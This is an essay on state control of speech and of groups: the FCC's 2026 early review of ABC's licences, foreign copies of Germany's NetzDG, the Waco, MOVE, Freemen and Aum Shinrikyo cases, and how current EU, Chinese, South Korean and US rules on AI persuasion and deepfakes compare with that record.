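The repeal of the Fairness Doctrine left broadcast licences and the public interest standard in place. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman under President Trump, has relied on both. When the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered the administration with remarks after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, Carr said that companies could act on Kimmel or face more work from the FCC. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. ABC later quoted those words in its lawsuit.

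The order of April 2026 covered all eight stations that ABC owns, in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia, Houston, San Francisco, Durham and Fresno. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the FCC had not used its power to review licences early for more than half a century, and had never reviewed all of a network's own stations at once. The official reason was discrimination. Carr said in an interview the day before the order that there was evidence Disney had categorised employees by race and gender, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*. Racial discrimination by a licensee would be a proper concern for the FCC, but Judge Loren AliKhan noted that Disney had answered every question in the discrimination investigation, which makes it hard to see what an early renewal would add.

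Carr also defends the review on the broader ground that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people", who give them free use of a valuable public resource in return for service in the public interest (Fortune, 2026). The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Red Lion*, and many defenders of regulation on the left have made the same argument for decades. The argument's weakness is that the chairman of the day can decide what the public interest requires. Carr has also opened investigations of CBS and NBC.

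ABC and Disney sued on 18 August. The government gave three main answers:

- Congress sends challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts, so a district judge had no power to hear the case.
- ABC had sued too early, because the FCC had not decided anything about the licences. Carr put the first two points together when he said that Disney was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court", as Hearn (2026) reported.
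- The FCC needed the renewal applications for its discrimination inquiry, an argument that Jacobson (2026), in *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*, quotes from the government's brief.

Courts normally wait for an agency to finish before hearing a challenge, but AliKhan ruled on 25 November that an early review in retaliation for speech is itself the unlawful act, and that its effects are hard to reverse. She wrote that the possible loss of a licence was enough "to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". She relied largely on public statements as evidence of motive. She counted eleven occasions in two years on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders".

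ABC's lawyers listed programmes the network had already changed, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). It had put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, on YouTube instead of television. It had also streamed a speech by Trump that it would otherwise not have carried. *The View*, a daytime talk show that Carr had been trying to bring under the equal-time rule, had stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. Even that simple rule exempts news programmes, so an official has to decide what counts as news.

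Kunzelman and Bedayn report that the injunction stops the early review while the case continues, but that the judge refused a wider order barring the FCC from "any actions, formal or informal" to influence ABC's editorial decisions. The judge refused because the network had not specified what other threats it feared. The refusal is understandable, since an order against informal pressure would be very hard to define or enforce, but informal pressure was what had worked for Nixon's staff. The FCC can still investigate Disney, and Carr can still comment publicly on Kimmel.

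On 30 November, Butts (2026) reported in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* that Carr had said the FCC would appeal. By early December there was no report that it had done so.

### Countries that copied the German removal law

Foreign governments can also copy these powers, including governments that the original lawmakers would not have trusted with them. Two weeks after the German parliament passed NetzDG in June 2017, members of Russia's ruling party introduced a bill that Reporters Without Borders called a copy of it. In 2019 Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss, of the Danish think tank Justitia, counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar laws, only three of which Freedom House rated free. A year later the count was 25.

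Some of these governments soon used the new powers on critics. Venezuela's law against hatred, passed in November 2017, gave platforms six hours to remove offending posts and set prison terms of up to 20 years. The following September, the authorities used it to jail two firefighters who had made a video comparing President Nicolás Maduro to a donkey. Turkey's 2020 law let the authorities slow a large platform until it was almost unusable if the company refused to appoint a local representative. Turkish courts have often ordered the removal of news reports about alleged corruption among officials.

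Singapore's law against online falsehoods is milder in practice, because ministers usually order a correction notice rather than a removal. Tworek warned in 2019 that officials could apply it to whatever they regarded as false. The first order, that November, went to an opposition politician, and the next few also went to opposition figures or critics of the government.

The word "copied" overstates Germany's responsibility, because Russia and Venezuela had censored opponents long before 2017 and would surely have found another way to do so. Germany gave them a respectable precedent and a convenient method. The foreign versions mostly left out the parts that had restrained the German authorities, such as the role of the courts. In Germany, the clearest complaint came from the AfD, after Twitter removed a post by Beatrix von Storch. Press coverage then gave the post far more attention than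 it would otherwise have had.

### The safeguards that held

Defenders of regulation reply that all this is a case for better safeguards, not for leaving powerful media alone. Some history supports them. According to the abstract of Tworek's 2015 article, American, British and German radio policies were surprisingly similar in the 1920s, then diverged because of political and cultural factors. Britain never turned the BBC into a party instrument, so state control was not enough to produce what happened in Germany. But it left nothing to slow the new government down once German politics went wrong.

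In the United States, the most reliable safeguard was the need to pass a new law. In the late 1930s, Roosevelt's allies in Congress twice introduced bills to ban newspapers from owning radio stations, and both failed. In 1972, Nixon's adviser on telecommunications, Clay Whitehead, proposed holding local stations responsible, when their licenses came up for renewal, for bias in the network news they carried. Newspapers and broadcasters denounced the plan, and it never became law. Both presidents got further when they could use the FCC's existing powers or make a telephone call.

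The 1927 act's ban on censorship was supposed to prevent all this, but it did very little because judges read it too narrowly to help Shuler. The limit on commissioners from one party has not helped much either, since the president chooses the chairman. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat now on the FCC, loudly criticised the ABC review but could not stop it.

Courts have become a better safeguard since Shuler's time. On the day ABC sued, AliKhan told the FCC to notify her if it sent any of the stations' licences to a formal hearing, and two days later she added that both sides would then have to be in court the next working day. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) includes both orders. They gave ABC some protection during the three months before she ruled, and other judges could easily issue similar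 ones. But rulings still work only if the government obeys them. In October 2026 another federal judge, Timothy Kelly, found that Trump had probably barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House because of their reporting. NPR reports that the White House has appealed and continues to limit their access despite his order.

Courts also can't act unless someone brings a case. In December 2024 Disney agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump that many outside lawyers thought it could have won. In 2026, under a new chief executive, it fought, and its lawyers included Paul Clement, a former Republican solicitor general. Few of the small stations that dropped right-wing preachers in the 1960s could have afforded such a settlement or legal team, and most never went to court.

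## What force against movements achieved and what it cost

American officials used overwhelming force against two small groups, in Philadelphia in 1985 and near Waco, Texas, in 1993, and at least 93 members died, about thirty of them children. In Montana in 1996 the FBI waited out another group, which surrendered without a shot being fired. Japanese police made the opposite mistake to the one in Philadelphia and Waco by doing too little. After members of Aum Shinrikyo murdered a lawyer who opposed it, police largely left the group alone for more than five years, until it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

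| | MOVE, Philadelphia, 1985 | Branch Davidians, Waco, 1993 | Freemen, Montana, 1996 | Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1989 to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime alleged | Illegal firearms, threats, contempt of court | Illegal machine guns and explosives | Fraud, threats against a judge | Kidnapping, then murder with nerve gas |
| What officials believed | Violent radicals, pointless to talk to | A fraud and the people he had duped | Committed believers who might accept a dignified way out | A religion, and so a delicate matter |
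| Method | Gunfire, explosives and a bomb, in one day | A raid, a 51-day siege, tear gas | Two arrests by ruse, then 81 days of waiting | Little until the subway attack, then mass raids |
| Deaths | 11 members | 4 agents, at least 82 members | None in the siege | At least 25 victims of the group |
| What followed | A fire that destroyed 61 homes | Lasting distrust, and a bombing in revenge | Trials and prison sentences | 13 executions, and surveillance since 2000 |

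### A bomb on a terraced house

John Africa founded MOVE, a Black radical group, in Philadelphia in the early 1970s. Its members lived communally and rejected modern technology and government authority. In 1978 a police siege of their house ended in gunfire that killed an officer, and nine members went to prison for the killing. By 1985 the group had moved to a terraced house on Osage Avenue, built a bunker on its roof and begun shouting obscenities through a loudspeaker. The neighbours, most of them also Black, complained for well over a year while the city did almost nothing.

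The city then tried to settle the matter in a day. On 13 May police arrived with arrest warrants for four people. When the members refused to come out, officers pumped in water and tear gas, set off explosives in the walls and fired more than 10,000 rounds in about 90 minutes. Late in the afternoon a police lieutenant dropped a bomb from a helicopter to destroy the bunker. The bomb started a fire, which officials let burn in the hope that it would destroy the bunker. Eleven people died, five of them children. The city could legally have taken the children into care beforehand, when they were out of the house, but did not.

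A commission appointed by the mayor called the bombing of an occupied house "unconscionable". The neighbours whose complaints had prompted the operation lost their homes in it. No official faced criminal charges, but the only adult survivor, Ramona Africa, served seven years for riot and conspiracy. In 1996 a jury ordered the city to pay $1.5 million to her and to relatives of two of the dead.

### The raid of 28 February

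The Branch Davidians were a small offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists who lived together at Mount Carmel, near Waco. Their leader, David Koresh, taught that he alone could open the Seven Seals on a scroll in the Book of Revelation, whose opening brings on the end of the world. He also had sex with his followers' young teenage daughters, but that was a matter for Texas, and the federal case concerned weapons. Koresh and his associates had at least 243 guns and 39 devices for turning semi-automatic weapons into machine guns, according to *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-Off in Waco, Texas* (Dennis, 1993), a review by a lawyer whom the Justice Department brought in from private practice.

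On 28 February 1993 about 76 agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) arrived in cattle trailers for a surprise search of the Branch Davidians' property. Koresh already knew they were coming, because a television cameraman had asked directions from a postman who was Koresh's brother-in-law. An undercover agent warned his superiors that Koresh knew, but they went ahead. Four agents and six Davidians died in the gunfight, and each side has always said that the other fired first.

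The ATF had consulted nobody who studied religion. The sociologist Nancy Ammerman pointed out in *Report to the Justice and Treasury Departments* (1993) that scholars at Baylor University, in Waco, had followed the Davidians for years. Agents had instead interviewed former members and at least one deprogrammer, and had no way to allow for their hostility to the group. Ammerman thought the ATF had planned for a military target because it was equipped for an armed assault.

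### Fifty-one days

The FBI took charge and besieged the complex. Its negotiators worked by telephone while the Hostage Rescue Team, a 50-man tactical unit, surrounded the building with army vehicles. Talking worked well at first. In six days Koresh let out 21 children and two elderly women, partly in return for broadcasts of his messages. On 2 March he promised that everyone would leave once a recorded sermon had aired on the radio. After it aired, Koresh said God had told him to wait.

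The negotiators wanted to reward each departure, but the on-site commander, Jeffrey Jamar, wanted to show Koresh that he was not in control. On 12 March two adults came out, and that night Jamar cut off the electricity despite the negotiators' objections. He later said he wanted the people inside to be as cold and wet as his own agents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas*. Koresh's deputy, Steve Schneider, called the power cut a "huge, huge set-back", and nobody left for a week. On 21 March, after seven more people had come out, the FBI began removing the Davidians' vehicles and playing Tibetan chants through loudspeakers at night, and it also played recordings of dying rabbits.

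The tactical team and the negotiators often didn't know what the other was doing. Tactical agents once spotted a .50-calibre rifle in a window and planned their movements around it. The negotiators, hoping to reduce the danger, told the Davidians to move it, and the agents then no longer knew where it was.

On 5 March, the FBI's own behavioural specialists Peter Smerick and Mark Young warned that steadily increasing pressure could lead to deaths, since every advance seemed to confirm Koresh's prophecy that enemies would surround his followers and kill them. Three days later they suggested pulling back, which would show the followers that he had been wrong. But on 9 March a new memo recommended switching the utilities off and on and moving equipment about unpredictably. The psychiatrist Alan Stone asked the agent responsible why the advice had changed. According to Stone's *Report and Recommendations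 Concerning the Handling of Incidents* (1993), the agent said he had offered the new suggestions only because the earlier ones had caused dissatisfaction.

The negotiators, like the tactical team, favoured pressure. On 22 March they proposed raising the stress in stages, with tear gas as the last resort, though they still rated the long-term prospects for a peaceful end as good. One more member left the next day, and no others left until the fire.

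### Koresh's offer to write about the Seven Seals

Two biblical scholars, James Tabor of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and Phillip Arnold, who ran a small religious institute in Houston, thought Koresh might respond to an argument from scripture. Arnold had offered the FBI his help early in the siege. On 16 March Schneider asked for a discussion with Arnold or another scholar, and said that 40 or 50 people might come out if a theologian could prove Koresh wrong. The FBI sent in a tape of Arnold but did not let him talk with the people inside.

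On 1 April Arnold and Tabor discussed Revelation on a local radio programme they knew the Davidians followed, and a lawyer later took a recording in to Koresh. Koresh believed the group had reached the fifth seal, in which some of the faithful have died and the rest must wait "a little season" before they die too. The scholars did not dispute that he had a message to deliver, but argued that the season could last long enough for him to leave, write the message down and reach a far larger audience.

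On 14 April Koresh wrote to his lawyer that he would come out once he had finished an explanation of the seals and copies were safely with Arnold and Tabor. He expected to need about 14 days. There were good reasons to doubt him, since he had broken his promise of 2 March and later hinted that he would leave after a sign in the sky or after Passover. Dennis concluded that Koresh was improvising his theology and that no scholar could influence him. But Koresh does seem to have been writing the explanation. On 18 April the FBI sent in typewriter equipment, and one survivor escaped the next day's fire with a computer disk holding his text on the first seal.

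Nobody can know whether Koresh would have kept his word, but the FBI can fairly be criticised for the comparison it made. Because the Davidians had about a year's supply of food, officials weighed an assault against a siege that might last a year. Testing Koresh's offer would have taken two more weeks, and Dennis's account of the Attorney General's briefings does not mention that option.

### Gas and fire

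Attorney General Janet Reno, who had taken office on 12 March, approved the assault on 17 April. The plan was to insert CS, a form of tear gas, into one part of the building and wait up to 48 hours for people to leave through the rest. Vehicles would start to dismantle the walls only after that. The army officers she consulted also warned that the Hostage Rescue Team had been on full alert for too long.

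The operation began at about 6 a.m. on 19 April. The Davidians fired on the vehicles, and the FBI switched to its fallback plan of gassing the whole building. By mid-morning the vehicles were also knocking holes in it, nearly two days ahead of schedule, and part of a roof collapsed. Around noon fire broke out in three places and spread quickly in a strong wind. Nine people escaped. The FBI had stocked cyanide antidotes in case of another Jonestown, but it kept the fire engines miles away, out of range of the Davidians' guns.

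### What four investigators concluded

Dennis, Stone and John Danforth, a former senator whom Reno appointed as special counsel in 1999, all concluded that the Davidians set the fire. The evidence for this is strong. Independent arson experts found three separate starting points and traces of accelerant, and a survivor told police that he had heard someone pass on the order to start the fires. Many of the dead, including Koresh, had died of gunshot wounds. But the three investigators disagreed about how much their shared conclusion settles.

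Dennis cleared the FBI almost completely. He accepted that the pressure tactics may have damaged the negotiators' credibility, but he doubted that gentler methods would have brought more people out. His best evidence was that parents had been willing to kill their own children. He thought neither force nor reason could have broken such devotion. But the specialists had warned in memos that pressure would draw the followers closer to Koresh, so we can't tell from their devotion on the last day how devoted they would have been without the pressure.

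Stone thought that the FBI's tactics "may well have precipitated" the decision to die. People inside had fired on heavily armed agents on 28 February, so he thought it unreasonable to expect them to surrender at the sight of more armour. He also objected to the gas, which officials had justified partly as a way to protect the children. Reno's advisers had told her that soldiers train in the gas, but soldiers take off their masks for only a few seconds. Stone found a medical report of a four-month-old baby who had spent two or three hours in a house full of tear gas and then 28 days in hospital. There were 25 children at Mount Carmel, many of them too young to walk out on their own.

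Ammerman put more weight on how the FBI thought about religion. Officials told her that religious beliefs were usually a convenient cover for crime, and they kept calling the residents hostages, although most had chosen to follow Koresh. She criticised the FBI for not consulting any specialists on such groups, while Stone thought it had all the knowledge it needed and ignored it. They agreed that Smerick and Young had understood the situation.

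Danforth spent 14 months and about $17 million on his investigation, and his staff interviewed 1,001 witnesses. His *Final Report to the Deputy Attorney General* (2000) found with certainty that federal agents had not started the fire or shot at the Davidians that day. However, he had agreed with Reno to look for "bad acts", not bad judgement, so he did not consider whether the raid or the gas assault had been wise. His statement that the government was "not responsible" for the tragedy therefore goes beyond what he investigated, and his findings do not address Stone's criticism.

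Danforth did find that a few FBI staff and government lawyers had kept quiet for six years about three pyrotechnic tear-gas rounds, which can start fires. An FBI agent had fired them about four hours before the fire and 75 feet from the building, but they did no harm. By August 1999, when the news came out, 61 per cent of Americans believed that federal agents had started the fire. In his preface, Danforth blamed the concealment more than anything else for the loss of public trust. In July 2000 an advisory jury rejected a $675 million wrongful-death claim by survivors and relatives, according to SPLC's *Conspiracy Mongers Continue to Denounce Government’s Role in Waco*.

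By then Timothy McVeigh had already bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City. The attack, on 19 April 1995, the second anniversary of the fire, killed 168 people. McVeigh had visited Waco during the siege, and he said the bombing was retaliation for Waco and for an earlier FBI siege in Idaho. He is responsible for the attack, but any account of the assault's consequences should include it.

### Eighty-one days in Montana

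In 1994 the FBI put its negotiators and tactical teams under one command. Two years later it faced the Freemen, who denied that the federal government had any authority over them. They issued worthless cheques for large sums, taught others to do the same and threatened a federal judge. On 25 March 1996 undercover agents lured two of the leaders, LeRoy Schweitzer and Daniel Petersen, away from the group's farm near Jordan, Montana, and arrested them without a fight. About twenty others, including children, stayed on the farm with many guns.

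This time the FBI kept most of its agents and vehicles out of sight. It let relatives visit and brought in dozens of intermediaries, including far-right politicians whom the group might trust. It also took advice from scholars of religion, Arnold among them. It cut off the electricity after ten weeks, whereas at Waco it had done so within two. The last sixteen people surrendered on 13 June. The patient approach did not let the leaders escape punishment, and Schweitzer later received a sentence of more than 22 years.

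The comparison with Waco makes the FBI look a little better than it should, because no agents had died at the start of the Freemen siege, the charges were mostly about money, and the Freemen did not expect to be martyrs. But the siege lasted a month longer than the one at Waco, which weakens the claim that the FBI cannot sustain a long wait.

### Why the Japanese police held back

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s, and it became a religious corporation in August 1989. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for parents whose children had joined, along with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge in the flat, but the local police treated the case as a disappearance. In June 1994 the group released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case against it. Eight people died, and police suspected a local man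 who had reported the attack. By the end of the year, police had found residue from sarin production near Aum's main site.

In early 1995 members of Aum kidnapped a man in Tokyo, and police finally prepared a large raid. The group expected it and attacked the city's subway on 20 March, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Two days later about 2,500 officers carried out the raid.

Apologetics Index, a Christian website critical of such groups, argues that the authorities had been "negligent and deferential" because Aum was a religion. That is harsh but partly true. Before 1945 the Japanese state had jailed religious leaders and destroyed their buildings, so post-war officials were wary of doing anything similar, and Aum was quick to sue its critics and complain of persecution. Other causes had nothing to do with religion. Some police work was poor, as when officers ignored a badge at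 the scene of a family's disappearance. Each prefecture also had its own police force, so nobody connected the cases, and no law yet specifically banned making sarin.

Some scholars were also too deferential. After the subway attack, a few American specialists on new religions travelled to Japan to warn that the police were threatening Aum's religious freedom.

### From a refused ban to permanent surveillance

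In October 1995 a Tokyo court dissolved Aum as a religious corporation. The government then asked for a complete ban under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952, which it had never used against an organisation. The Public Security Examination Commission, which acts independently of the government, refused in January 1997. The act required a clear danger that the group would commit such violence again, and the commission did not see one in a bankrupt organisation whose leaders were in jail.

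Aum has carried out no mass attack since, so the refusal to ban it looks right. But the group recovered. *The Application of the Subversive Activities Prevention Law and Aum Shinrikyo* (2001) cites police estimates of more than 1,000 members, and reports that the group was making about ¥6 billion a year from selling cheap computers. Frightened residents protested wherever members settled. In December 1999 parliament passed a law that stopped short of a ban. It applies only to organisations whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder as part of the group's activities. That test is much narrower than "heresy", the ground on which China was then suppressing Falun Gong.

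The law has two levels, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains:

1. **Surveillance.** The commission may place a group under observation for up to three years at a time if, for example, the mastermind of the murders still has influence over it. Every three months the group must report its members, property and finances. Officials may inspect its premises, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence.
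2. **Restrictions.** If the group blocks inspections or withholds reports, or appears likely to kill again, the commission may forbid it to use certain buildings or accept gifts for up to six months.

The Public Security Examination Commission first ordered surveillance of Aum in January 2000 and has renewed it eight times. The surveillance now covers three successor groups, the largest called Aleph. Courts convicted 190 people over Aum's crimes, and the state hanged Asahara and twelve others in July 2018. The commission decided in 2021 that his death had changed nothing, because his followers still revered him and kept teachings that implicitly recommended murder.

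Aleph has been under almost continuous restrictions since March 2023, after it left required items out of all four of its reports for 2022. In its latest order, issued in September 2026, the commission found that Asahara's second son had secretly been directing Aleph's personnel and accounts. Police had found tens of millions of yen in cash at the home he shared with Asahara's widow, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Police seize tens of millions of yen in raid* (2026). On 2 November the Public Security Intelligence Agency applied for a ninth renewal of its surveillance. It also wants the groups to report how they collect money. The current surveillance term ends on 31 January 2027, and the commission had not announced a decision by early December.

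This is a fairly good compromise. Members may still meet, pray and recruit, and a panel outside the agency decides every three years whether to continue. But the panel has never refused a renewal, and the law doesn't limit how many there can be. Some of the grounds have also shifted from acts towards opinions. The agency treats devotion to a dead man as proof of his influence, and it cites the neighbours' fear as a reason to continue, although fear is not evidence of a plot. The lack of another attack could mean that surveillance works or that the group no longer intends violence.

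Japanese courts have occasionally ruled in favour of Aum's successor groups. In 2017 a Tokyo court cancelled the surveillance of one splinter group, though a higher court restored it. In 2010 the Tokyo police publicly blamed Aum for shooting the national police chief, after failing to bring charges before the legal deadline. Aleph, a successor group, sued and won ¥1 million, according to a Japanese website on official misconduct, and the appeal court called the accusation an abuse of power.

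### Why some responses were excessive and one was late

All four groups had weapons, so weapons do little to explain the different outcomes. Who would have benefited from delay matters more. On Osage Avenue and at Mount Carmel, the police had the group surrounded, and officials had largely set the deadlines themselves. Worsening conditions at Mount Carmel were a reason to worry about the children, but the children were also the people least able to escape gas and fire. Aum, by contrast, could move freely and targeted strangers, and every month of delay gave it more time to make sarin.

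Officials in both countries also misjudged what the groups' religious beliefs meant for police work. American agents dismissed Koresh's theology as a pretext, so they didn't expect a siege to strengthen it. Japanese police let a religion's legal status deter them from investigating ordinary crimes. Ammerman's rule was that the state should intervene only on clear evidence of crime, and then as unintrusively as possible. The FBI roughly followed it in Montana, where it arrested two men for specific offences and gave the rest time to surrender. In Japan, the rule would have justified acting earlier. A search warrant over the Sakamoto family's disappearance might not have uncovered the murders, but it would have been far less intrusive than the raids of 1995.

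## Current rules on AI persuasion, judged by the earlier record

Ammerman's rule of waiting for clear evidence of a crime depends on officials knowing whom they are dealing with, as the FBI did at the farm in Montana. When a chatbot persuades someone, officials may not know who wrote its instructions, and usually only the user has read the conversation. Most of the current laws are less than three years old, and legislators wrote several of them with fake videos in mind.

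### What is familiar and what is new

AI most resembles broadcasting in how few companies dominate it. A handful train the strongest models and run the chatbots most people use, much as NBC and CBS once supplied most of what Americans heard on the radio. But broadcasters needed frequencies, which the government controlled and could attach conditions to, whereas an AI company mainly needs computing power and customers. Regulating only the largest companies would also leave gaps, since researchers made a small, free model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

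In other ways a chatbot is more like the Unification Church's recruiters than like Father Coughlin. It talks with one person in private, responds to that person's objections, and may continue for months. Church members had to spend days with guests, most of whom never joined. A company can run a million conversations in an evening at little cost, so a method that fails far more often could still change more minds. People worried most about messages tailored to the individual, but in experiments so far, tailoring has made messages only slightly more persuasive.

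The speaker is also harder to identify. A chatbot's answer may reflect choices by the company that trained the model, the business that wrote instructions for a particular service, and whoever pays that business. Foreign-agent registration works only if there is an identifiable agent. But a chatbot conversation usually leaves a written record, so a court could read exactly what the chatbot told a voter. Jurors in David Molko's case would have had to rely on people's memories of a weekend on a farm.

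| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Nearest earlier measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force since February 2025 | Bans on subliminal advertising | Probably misses harm to elections |
| EU labelling duties | In force since August 2026; marking of AI output due from 2 December | Sponsor announcements on radio | A label doesn't reveal who wrote the instructions |
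| China's labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Foreign-agent labels | Hidden labels help the state trace material |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Laws on high-control groups | No independent court |
| South Korea's election deepfake ban | In force since January 2024 | Suppression in advance, as in *Near* | Covers even labelled material |
| US state deepfake laws | Struck down in California and Hawaii, partly blocked in Montana, enforceable in Minnesota | "False news" laws | Vague or speculative harm |
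| US order on "woke AI" | In force since July 2025 | The radio commission's bias against "propaganda stations" | Officials judge ideology |
| US review of models before release | Operating on unpublished terms | Broadcast licensing | No public standard |

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI outright. One of the bans covers manipulation, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what a regulator has to establish:

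1. **A covered act.** Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore applies both to developers and to businesses that use their models.
2. **A technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. **Distorted behaviour.** The aim or the effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
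4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.
5. **A causal link.** The technique plausibly led to the changed behaviour, and the behaviour to the harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the ban in more detail, though *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they are not binding. Under the guidelines, a company can break the ban without intending to, unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken proper precautions. A chatbot that invents facts by mistake does not break the ban if its provider has warned users that this happens. Emotional appeals are lawful if they are open and the information is accurate. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is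 higher.

Bans on subliminal messages long predate the AI rules. In 1957 an American market researcher, James Vicary, claimed that messages flashed too briefly to notice had sold more popcorn and Coca-Cola at a New Jersey cinema. He later admitted that he had hardly any data, but regulators in several countries still banned the practice. EU law forbids it in broadcast advertising, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* reports that the Commission thinks the AI ban supports that rule. The older ban did little damage to free speech because hardly anyone wanted to use subliminal messages. The AI ban also covers "manipulative" techniques, which could describe much ordinary salesmanship, so its requirement of significant harm matters much more.

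The manipulation ban does fairly well on the five questions. It targets a technique and its consequences rather than opinions, companies can challenge fines in court, and milder EU rules on labelling and data protection apply alongside it. Its weak point is its definitions. The guidelines extend the definition of subliminal techniques to those that affect how people form values and opinions, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective. France's offence of psychological subjection has a similar problem, and under both laws officials are limited mainly by having to prove serious damage.

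That limit also means the ban probably doesn't protect elections. The guidelines recognise financial, physical and psychological harm, and a voter persuaded to switch candidates may suffer none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that, under data protection law, political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Their developers will have to document them, log their use and allow for human oversight, but a 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027. A separate EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry labels that include the sponsor's name since October 2025. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. Small American radio stations reacted similarly to the Fairness Doctrine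 by dropping right-wing preachers.

### Labels in Europe and China

The AI Act's labelling duties are closer to what Brandeis had in mind. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must say it is one. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, told its members that regulators could enforce the key transparency duties from 2 August 2026.

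Developers must also mark AI-generated material in a way that software can detect. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to move the deadline for this from 2 August to 2 December 2026. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It also added new bans to the AI Act, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains, but these mainly concern apps that make fake nude images.

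Labels restrict little speech, but they may also do little to reduce persuasion. In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans in 2025, Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a policy message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, even though people generally believed the label. Labels are more useful against impersonation, because a fake recording of a president depends on listeners thinking it is real. They are least useful against a biased chatbot, because the user already knows it is a machine and the label does not reveal who wrote or paid for its instructions, which is the information American law has required foreign agents to disclose since 1938.

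China has required labels on AI-generated material since 1 September 2025. Companies must add a visible or audible label, and a hidden label in the file with the company's identity and a reference number for the item. Platforms must check for hidden labels and flag material they suspect is AI-generated, and people who post AI-generated material must declare it. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must keep a record of this for at least six months.

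The Chinese rules could protect people from fraud as well as the European ones do. But they also create a record of who asked for an unlabelled video, and the Chinese police have jailed people for what they posted. In *Lamont*, the US Supreme Court worried that people would be afraid to put their names to a request for a foreign magazine. No independent court limits what Chinese officials do with their record, so a disclosure rule that would be mild elsewhere gives the state another means of surveillance.

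### China's rules on artificial companions

China has gone further than most countries in regulating emotional dependence on AI. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) described as a significant expansion from controlling content to preventing psychological harm. Five government bodies, including the police ministry, issued the final version on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules took effect on 15 July.

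The Chinese rules apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. According to a summary by Latham & Watkins, companies must assess the services' safety, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly users. The draft also forbade companies to set "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, a concern that former members of the Unification Church would recognise. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, presents the rules as a response to the technology's growing risks.

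Some of these duties are easy to defend because they target conduct that a witness could describe, as Japan's donations law does. They include reminding users to take a break and limiting what a company may sell to a lonely pensioner. But Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the draft also barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities. The government that banned Falun Gong decides which religious activities are illegal. A company that wants to keep its service open will probably stop its chatbots from discussing religion at all, and users have no independent court to complain to.

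### South Korea's ninety-day ban

In December 2023, South Korea's parliament banned realistic AI-generated campaign material during the 90 days before an election. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Outside that period, people may publish such material if they label it.

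The definition is fairly narrow, and a fixed period is better than a permanent ban. But the law fails the test of whether milder tools would do. Parliament thought a label was enough for a video shown 91 days before a vote, yet the same labelled video is illegal from the 90th day. Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign used an AI avatar of him in the 2022 presidential election, and everybody knew it was artificial. Under the present law, a candidate could not use such an avatar in the last 90 days before a vote, although nobody would be deceived.

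Enforcement has been uneven. South Korea's election commission found 129 deepfakes it judged unlawful in less than three weeks before the 2024 parliamentary election, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Yet MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes two fines of 5 million won each, in December 2025, as the first enforcement case. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Officials told reporters that much of the material circulated in closed online groups they could not see, according to Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*. One dispute concerned a picture of a man, seen only from behind, who looked like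 the politician Cho Kuk.

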